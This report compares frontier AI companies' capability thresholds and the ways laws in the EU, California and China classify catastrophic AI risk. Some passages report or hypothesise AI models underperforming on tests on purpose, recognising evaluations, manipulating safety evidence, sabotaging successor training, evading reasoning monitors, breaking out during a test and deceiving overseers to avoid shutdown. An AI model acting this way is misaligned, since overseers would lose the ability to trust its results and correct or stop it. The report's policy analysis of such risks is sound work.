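Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to 15 July and includes a revised threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that the threshold used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may already provide significant uplift to such groups but do not meet the new threshold.

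Anthropic says in its changelog that the revision better tracks the threat it is concerned about. Substituting for a rare expert is a clearer test than "significant help", which a good search engine could also provide. But the new test is harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it when its models may have been close to meeting the old one. Zvi considers expertise a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will now consider only that scenario.

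The company also estimated how likely a catastrophe from novel weapons is, by multiplying the chances of three steps. Zvi gives the figures:

- Each threat actor has a 1 to 10 percent chance of making an attempt.
- Each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
- Such a weapon, once made, has a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade of being used or escaping.

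Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that Zvi quotes are exactly ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, so they seem to assume about ten actors. The top of each range is 400 times the bottom.

Zvi thinks even the top estimate may be too low. He expects more attempts because large states have a long history of weapons programmes. Weapons can also escape by accident, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk. He also objects to treating each of the three steps as unlikely when Anthropic thinks the first is probably happening already.

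A small probability can still represent a large risk. The top estimate is 0.2 percent a year, and Anthropic expects damage at least ten times that of COVID-19. If COVID-19 cost $14.4 trillion, as Stix and colleagues assumed, the expected loss would be nearly $290 billion a year at the top of the range and about $700 million at the bottom. Anthropic thinks it implausible that a pathogen alone would cause human extinction.

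The most troubling finding concerned the safeguards against known weapons rather than the models. Anthropic's filters are supposed to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic. Many of the vendors that hired these contractors could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker.

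Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good news, but it depends on the model having found the dangerous conversations among millions of harmless ones.

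In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic ended this access the day it found out. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap on the contractor platforms increased real-world risk, but says the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

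Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off on those platforms, rated the risk very low. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low because the original assumed safeguards that were missing from part of the traffic. The abilities of the February models have not changed.

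## How do AI developers turn risk categories into thresholds?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer requires stronger protection. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because of such a threshold. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also publish thresholds in their safety frameworks, which list the severe risks a company watches for and describe what it will do as its models improve.

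### From a harm to a test

A developer starts with a harm it wants to prevent, works out what abilities a model would need to cause or enable it, and tests new models for those abilities. If a model has or might have them, the developer adds safeguards.

OpenAI went through these steps in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. The harm was a cyberattack on well-protected systems. The ability was finding unknown security flaws in many such systems and developing ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI calls this level of ability "Critical". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

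OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and tests. It also required its strictest security for any work involving the model, and much of that work stopped until staff could move it to safer systems. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

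The method lets a developer act before any harm occurs, without guessing who might attack. Its weakness is that tests measure the real ability only indirectly. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores on some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that high scores don't prove the model has reached it, so the company also consults experts and runs slower, more expensive trials. A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. OpenAI's examples of fairly weak models include one that may subtly underperform on a test when told to.

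### Anthropic's four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. For each of the policy's four thresholds, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

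A model reaches Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for known chemical and biological weapons when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep at least its ASL-3 protections, which include filters, special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and security controls.

To reach Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, wording the company adopted in May. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must be able to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would extend its protections to more kinds of request, identify the most worrying routes to such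 a weapon, and advise policymakers on how to detect them early.

"Otherwise" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI similarly compares its models with the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline matters because small improvements compound. If each of five models in a row were 20 percent more helpful than the last, no single step would look big, but the fifth model would be about two and a half times as helpful as the baseline.

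The threshold for misaligned models covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The systems must also be capable enough of acting alone and of subterfuge that they could plausibly commit sabotage that creates "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global disaster. Anthropic thinks this currently applies most to models inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety. Because reliance and access are part of the definition, a company could cross this threshold without a new model, by relying more on an existing one or giving it more access.

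Anthropic's own commitment here is mainly to describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic based its argument on eight linked claims, including that its models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that existing safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder forms. The argument depends on the quality of the tests behind it, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

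The last threshold is for models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now it tests only AI research. When its models meet this threshold, the company plans to:

- run ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
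- keep central logs of all critical AI development, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state, and have AI search them for threats from employees and from AI systems;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by examining their internal workings;
- become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than all the participants in its reward programme combined;
- publish its findings, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

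According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished its work on finding ways past its safeguards on 6 October. It had compared an automated system with the results of its reward programmes for biological-weapons filters between April and September.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* explains that under the earlier policy, if a model reached a certain threshold, the company would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

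Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay development as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safety measures match theirs. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* separates out the mitigations Anthropic promises regardless of its competitors. For weapons, these are actual protections, while for automated research Anthropic commits to pursuing goals on a public roadmap. It describes those goals as "not hard commitments".

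### Has AI research sped up enough?

Anthropic reaches its research threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of gains into one, which is a higher bar than doubling one year's gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate, because progress need not rise in proportion to research input.

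Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models. In July, the company added that AI does not meet the test if it merely offsets a slowdown. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored that rate, progress would be twice as fast as without AI, but Anthropic would not have crossed the threshold. The company says the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

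The events of autumn 2026 support this. Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would give a 76-fold gain instead of an 81-fold one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that their catastrophic risk was low. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

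Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, and that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in its share offering prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what current models had done. The day before, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the prospectus was describing where the company's research is heading, not that single model.

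Acting on a forecast lets a developer respond earlier, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research responsible is already finished. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that it has in the past recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they see the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

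The announcement also leaves a gap in the policy. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the research threshold. Its promises to delay and its duty to obtain outside review both refer to such models. If the company meets the threshold through its overall pace, it is not obvious which model, if any, is highly capable. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications.

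### Why is automated research on the list?

Faster research is on the list because it shortens the time available to deal with the other risks, although it doesn't injure anyone by itself. Suppose a developer expects its models to gain a dangerous ability in a year and needs nine months to build safeguards against it. If the pace of progress doubles, the ability arrives after six months, three months before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic gives much the same reason in its policy, writing that AI research alone could cause all the threats on its list "(and more)" to develop very quickly. In the terms of Hendrycks and colleagues, faster research is a contributing cause, like a race between companies.

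Automation could also weaken the tests that every other threshold depends on. Anthropic expects that AI systems at this level might do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments and also be good at deception. It therefore recommends that developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Anyone approving such an assessment would be relying partly on systems that might have done so. The August Risk Report already includes Claude's review of one risk assessment.

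Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, as a possible early warning that AI could soon automate research in other fields. At the same time, it demoted a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had originally chosen required stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version of the AI research threshold then in force, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

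### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of AI capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says self-improvement could create new challenges for human control. Each category has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

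In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

For self-improvement, OpenAI's High level means an effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach its Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. This is a much higher bar than Anthropic's, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. If AI sustainably tripled a company's pace of progress, the company could have crossed Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

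OpenAI's current thresholds date from April 2025, when the company removed persuasion from its tracked risks. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk. OpenAI added research categories for models that might conceal their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown. These behaviors are central to most accounts of rogue AI, but a research category has no threshold that triggers safeguards.

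OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework lists different risks: cyberattacks, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It divides loss of control into three tiers, based on how well a model can act alone and deceive people. At Tier 2, a model does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection across many kinds of test. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and even monitoring its written reasoning cannot reliably show whether it is evading control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

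A single company can treat loss of control as a main category in one document and mostly as a research topic in another. The difference probably comes from the law. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet the requirements of the EU's code of practice, which names loss of control and manipulation, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own priorities.

OpenAI is also changing when its safeguards apply. After the Hugging Face breach and the first worrying results from Astra, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of this kind continues. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* organised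 safeguards by stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. A threshold that a company checks only before release is of little use if the model can break out during a test, as happened in the Hugging Face breach.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, they cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. The company also runs early-warning tests, which are meant to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind reviews the case for its safety before release. For advanced AI research abilities, it also does this review before large-scale use inside the company,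 because a model that speeds up research could be dangerous even if it is never released.

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, had a level for models that could obtain resources and run copies of themselves. The company later replaced this with an exploratory approach to misalignment. Under this approach, it would assess whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control if nobody adds further safeguards. At the lower of two levels, the company proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, the model could get around that monitoring, and the company said the remedy needed further research.

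| Framework | Risks with thresholds or tiers | Dropped or downgraded | Treatment of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Nuclear and radiological weapons, self-copying | A threshold for sabotage, which also depends on how people use the model |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons | Mostly research categories |
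| OpenAI, governance framework | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Nothing | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research | Self-copying | Exploratory levels for undermining control |

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. In the summer that OpenAI gave its first Critical rating to a model for its hacking ability, equivalent ability alone would not have triggered anything under Anthropic's policy.

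### How good are the frameworks?

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). It drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent, because no company did well on much of what the study assessed.

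Microsoft scored 25 percent on one criterion, how well its framework covered the risks described in the research literature. The framework tracks three things: CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which includes the ability to do AI research.

Coverage, however, makes up only 5 percent of the overall score, because it is half of a component worth 40 percent of risk identification, which is itself a quarter of the total. Perfect coverage of the literature would have raised Microsoft's overall score by less than 4 points. The study mainly criticized companies for rarely stating in numbers how much risk they will tolerate, rarely naming a level of ability at which they would pause development, and doing little to look systematically for unknown risks.

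The scores cover only written policies, so they don't measure how well a company carries out its promises. Anthropic's missing filters, for example, would not have affected its score. Several policies have changed since they were scored. Anthropic's current version relies more on outside review, but Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause, which moved the policy further from what SaferAI recommends.

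### Do the lists follow the tests?

One objection to sorting risks by capability is that companies may list the risks they know how to test, which are not necessarily the most serious. Company documents partly support this. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable, so a severe risk that nobody can measure would not be tracked, however likely it is. Anthropic also says it focuses on AI research partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than energy, robotics or weapons development.

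OpenAI argues that AI assistance is less useful for developing nuclear weapons because fissile material and specialised equipment are scarce, which is a reason to think the risk is smaller. It also says that outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons development because much of the necessary information is secret. That secrecy is a reason to think OpenAI cannot judge how large the risk is, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

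Developers argue for a short list of thresholds partly because their attention is limited. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on "our most central measures" for the risks it considers most important, and it handles other concerns through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Each extra threshold needs tests, staff and effective safeguards, and a company with 30 thresholds might handle all of them badly. Thresholds also need to be measurable in practice, because one that no one can measure will either never trigger a safeguard or trigger one whenever somebody is worried.

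This is a good argument for having few thresholds, but a weaker one for having a short list of risks, because a company can respond to a risk it cannot score. OpenAI's governance framework includes harmful manipulation even though the company has no mature test for it. OpenAI plans instead to look for influence campaigns after release, which it thinks may work better than testing a model beforehand. Anthropic's sabotage threshold calls for a written argument that outsiders can criticise, rather than relying on a single test.

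## Which catastrophic risks do laws and official bodies name?

The EU, California and China all list weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control as AI risks. They differ more on manipulation, discrimination and slow damage to society, and on what a developer must do about a listed risk.

### The EU's four specified risks

In July 2025 the European Commission published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter, which specifies four systemic risks that every company signing the chapter must assess. The EU uses "systemic risks" to mean large-scale risks from the most capable models.

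| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do |

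For both weapons and cyberattacks, the code gives two examples of how a model could add to the danger. It could make an attack much easier for malicious people to attempt, or greatly increase the damage. These correspond roughly to Anthropic's separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The EU's definition would therefore cover a model that was useless to beginners but helped a few expert virologists make something worse than any existing pathogen.

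Whether a case falls under the manipulation entry depends on who the target is. A chatbot that tricked one pensioner into giving up her savings would not qualify, but one that deceived a finance minister during a banking crisis might.

The other three entries each describe something a model enables. The loss-of-control entry instead describes people losing control of a model and lists possible causes, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having its goals changed. The entries can therefore overlap. If a model deceived the executives who were deciding whether to shut it down, the developer could file the case under loss of control or manipulation.

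The chairs of the drafting group assumed that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the Act another way.

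### How a company adds a fifth risk

Companies that sign the code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. For example, a developer's monitoring might suggest that long conversations with its newest model leave some teenagers more depressed. Developers must draw on the code's examples, which include public mental health, so the company would add the problem to its list of possible systemic risks. It would then assess whether the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whether it has a significant impact on the EU market, and whether it can spread at scale.

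The company also considers features that make a risk more worrying, such as how fast the harm could happen, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a few people could cause it. But the first question matters most. If older and weaker chatbots depress teenagers just as much, the company can argue that the risk isn't specific to frontier capabilities and leave it off the final list, which it can't do with the four specified risks.

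### Why fundamental rights left the core list

The law firm Gilbert + Tobin says the drafters "seesawed" over what counts as a systemic risk. Early drafts required companies to assess discrimination. In March 2025 the third draft moved discrimination to a second list (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025, *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*). That draft called the second list "optional", where earlier drafts had called it "additional". The change affected much more than rights, because the second list covered major accidents, failures of critical infrastructure and harm to the environment as well as privacy, freedom of expression and sexual images of children.

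The drafters' first reason was legal. The chairs think the core of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk is that the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, but even fairly weak models can discriminate. The second reason was that other laws, including the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms, seemed better suited to these problems.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, disputes both reasons in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). On the first, CDT argues that a widely used model can do enormous harm through its reach, even if the harm itself is not new. It also cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against it, which suggests that some discrimination grows with capability.

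On the second point, CDT found gaps in the other laws. Platform rules on assessing risks to rights apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished products, not to the models inside them. If a small firm builds a recruitment tool on a biased model, it has to manage the bias only as far as its own design choices can reduce it, and it can't retrain the model. The model's developer can retrain it, but the third draft did not require the developer to check for bias.

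The drafters' reading seems legally stronger. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and mentions fundamental rights only afterwards, among the things such a risk might damage. The critics can point to the Act's explanatory note on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*. It gives discriminatory content as an example and treats the risks as growing with a model's reach, but a recital only explains the law. Caroli, who helped write the Act as a parliamentary staff member, and her co-authors argue that large-scale adoption is enough to make a risk systemic. The critics' practical argument is better than their legal one, because the recruitment firm cannot fix the model.

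The final code is a partial compromise. When companies list candidate risks, they must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company must therefore consider discrimination, but it can still drop it if it concludes that its model's advanced capabilities are not the cause.

### What a model has to do under American law

California's SB 53 defines its risks by conduct. Besides reaching the law's threshold for harm, the incident must involve a frontier model that does at least one of these things:

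- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the weapons item clearly describes misuse. The condition about human oversight excludes some cyberattacks from California's list. If a gang uses a model to disable a national payment system, the attack falls outside the list when gang members direct the model at every step, however much damage it does, but probably falls inside when they set an agent loose and stop watching. The EU's code covers both cases. The gang would be breaking other laws either way, but the definition determines which dangers a developer has to assess in advance.

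SB 53 has a separate list of incidents that developers must report, which focuses more on rogue behaviour. It includes any loss of control over a frontier model that kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Neither list includes manipulating voters.

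New York's original RAISE Act covered only the creation or use of a CBRN weapon and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The 2026 amendment replaced these categories with California's wording, which lists evading control as a separate category.

Congress has passed no equivalent law. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the longest list of risks among the American texts. Its "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control, scheming by an AI system, weaponisation by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and the labour market. Ortega and Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, group the bill with SB 53 and the EU code as texts that would make developers assess and reduce loss-of-control threats.

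Three newer proposals were in circulation in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*: Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would cover rogue agents as well as faulty ones. None of the four proposals is law.

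### Weapons and loss of control in China's frameworks

China's main official classification is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee on cybersecurity publishes. The first version, from 2024, had two groups of risk. Version 2.0, from September 2025, had three:

- Endogenous risks come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms, poor training data and insecure systems.
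- Application risks come from how people use it, for example in crime or cyberattacks.
- Derivative risks are the knock-on effects on employment, the environment, ethics and the social order.

Version 2.0 treats help with weapons as an application risk, which it describes as a loss of control over "knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Loss of control here means that extremists might get this knowledge from a model trained on a very wide range of material. Unlike CBRN, the list includes missiles and leaves out radiological weapons.

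The framework lists loss of control over AI under derivative risks and describes a future system that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. This placement is surprising because most derivative risks are gradual changes in society. The International AI Safety Report puts the same danger under malfunctions. A reader comparing only the headings could easily conclude that one document ignored the subject.

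The committee published version 3.0 in September 2026. It keeps the three groups and adds a dedicated framework for managing risks from AI agents, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The addition makes sense because an agent can combine all three kinds of risk in one incident. A flaw in an agent's training might lead it to misuse a company's payment system, and the loss might spread to other firms.

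A second Chinese framework is closer to those of Western AI companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 as voluntary guidance for developers. Its four categories are misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. Unlike the International AI Safety Report, it separates loss of control from ordinary failures.

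The two organisations also proposed "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" as early warnings. These cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control, which are nearly the same four risks as in the code the EU published in the same month. The overlap suggests that Chinese and European technical experts were worried about the same things, but it doesn't show that their regulators agree, because neither document is a binding law.

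### Five areas of impact

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published its report in November 2026. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Cambridge led it. Contributors came from companies such as Huawei and Alibaba and from foreign groups such as SaferAI, but the report does not represent any institution's official position. It does not cover military uses of AI.

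The report sorts risks by their impact into five areas:

| Area | Examples | Current evidence, in the report's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Fraud, cyberattacks, access to dangerous knowledge | Many incidents, growing fast |
| Information integrity | Deepfakes, false news | Synthetic and false content keeps spreading |
| Critical systems | Failures in finance, health care or energy | More high-risk uses, with rising risks of failure |
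| Social cognition and structure | Lost jobs, weaker learning, dependence on chatbots | Effects still emerging and building up over time |
| Catastrophic and existential | Loss of control, deception, self-replication, spread of dangerous capabilities | Limited real-world exposure, with evidence mainly from tests and experts |

The scheme is not fully consistent, because four of the areas describe kinds of impact while "misuse" describes a cause. The report's example of damage to information is a deepfake video falsely claiming that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from Ireland's 2025 presidential election. Someone made that video on purpose, so it would fit just as well under misuse. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that a single incident often involves several areas and says it has classified risks by their primary impact.

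The problem is clearest with weapons. A model that gives a terrorist dangerous knowledge belongs under misuse, but the spread of dangerous capabilities is one of the main examples of catastrophic risk. The report doesn't draw the possible distinction between one person getting help, as misuse, and the wider availability of that help, as catastrophic risk. Its later assessments move between the two categories. It counts models' ability to provide dangerous knowledge as evidence that misuse is becoming more prominent, then cites an expert warning about biological misuse as a reason to keep assessing catastrophic risk.

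The classification matters because each area gets its own evidence rating. If an AI-assisted biological attack is classified as misuse, it shares a rating with voice-cloning scams, which are very common. Catastrophic risk is rated as having limited real-world evidence, which is much more accurate for biological weapons.

Some of the incident evidence comes from a monitor of media reports run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, and its 2026 count had passed the 2025 figure by August. According to the report, changes in press coverage and collection methods affect these totals. Counting incidents also gives more weight to frequent harms, since a pandemic might produce only one record while a thousand separate scams could produce a thousand.

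The report's method for setting priorities largely avoids the classification problem. It asks how urgent a particular situation is and how bad the consequences could be, and gives a response for each combination:

| | Localised, fairly easy to correct | Widespread or hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release, and keep ways to intervene |
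| Less urgent | Routine management and periodic review | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment |

Risks from the same area can fall into different cells. A wave of scams calls for a quick response, while a model that might help make a pathogen calls for testing before anyone can use it, whichever of the two areas it came from. The report sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or consequences, so two governments could place the same model in different cells. It gives firmer guidance on AI that could lead towards superintelligence, advising developers to proceed cautiously until they have established that such systems are safe and controllable.

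### How often do other governments mention these risks?

The most capable models come mainly from the United States and China, but people use them everywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments without a frontier developer have put in writing. The sample includes the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

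Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from original texts instead of summaries, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. When a complete search found nothing, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence, so that readers could distinguish a government with no rule from one nobody had examined.

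Many laws mention only "AI", so Schwab and colleagues had to decide which texts were about general-purpose AI. A text could qualify by defining general-purpose AI or a type of it, or by addressing a risk specific to such systems. Any provision on loss of control or CBRN uplift qualified automatically, even in a law about AI in general. The researchers called these two risks "brightlines" because they considered them inherent to advanced general-purpose capabilities and absent from narrow AI. Provisions on other risks, including cyberattacks, did not qualify automatically.

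The reasoning is questionable for weapons, because biological design tools are narrow systems that could also help an attacker. A rule aimed at such tools would address weapons uplift but not general-purpose AI. However, the choice makes the results more striking, because the researchers found very few provisions on these two risks even though their method included such provisions more readily than any others.

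Among provisions on assessing systemic risk, 21 covered fundamental rights and 21 covered cyber risks, compared with 11 each for loss of control and CBRN uplift. Twenty-nine covered risks that cut across several domains. These figures overlap because a provision can cover more than one risk. Five of the 11 provisions on CBRN came from EU texts that apply before a model's release. In the sample, only the EU and South Korea have passed binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's law refers to infrastructure, public health, rights and financial stability, but not to weapons or loss of control.

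The gap is clearer among prohibitions, where only one of the 127 that the study found concerned CBRN weapons and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. Ninety concerned how people use AI, 24 what a system can do, and 13 a harmful result. Governments have mostly banned things, such as sexual images of children or election deepfakes, for which they already had a suitable kind of law.

Most jurisdictions lack a public rule that puts a duty on the people who build or supply AI. General bans on chemical and biological weapons still apply there to anyone who uses AI to make a nerve agent. The study also left out national security rules, which may well cover AI and weapons.

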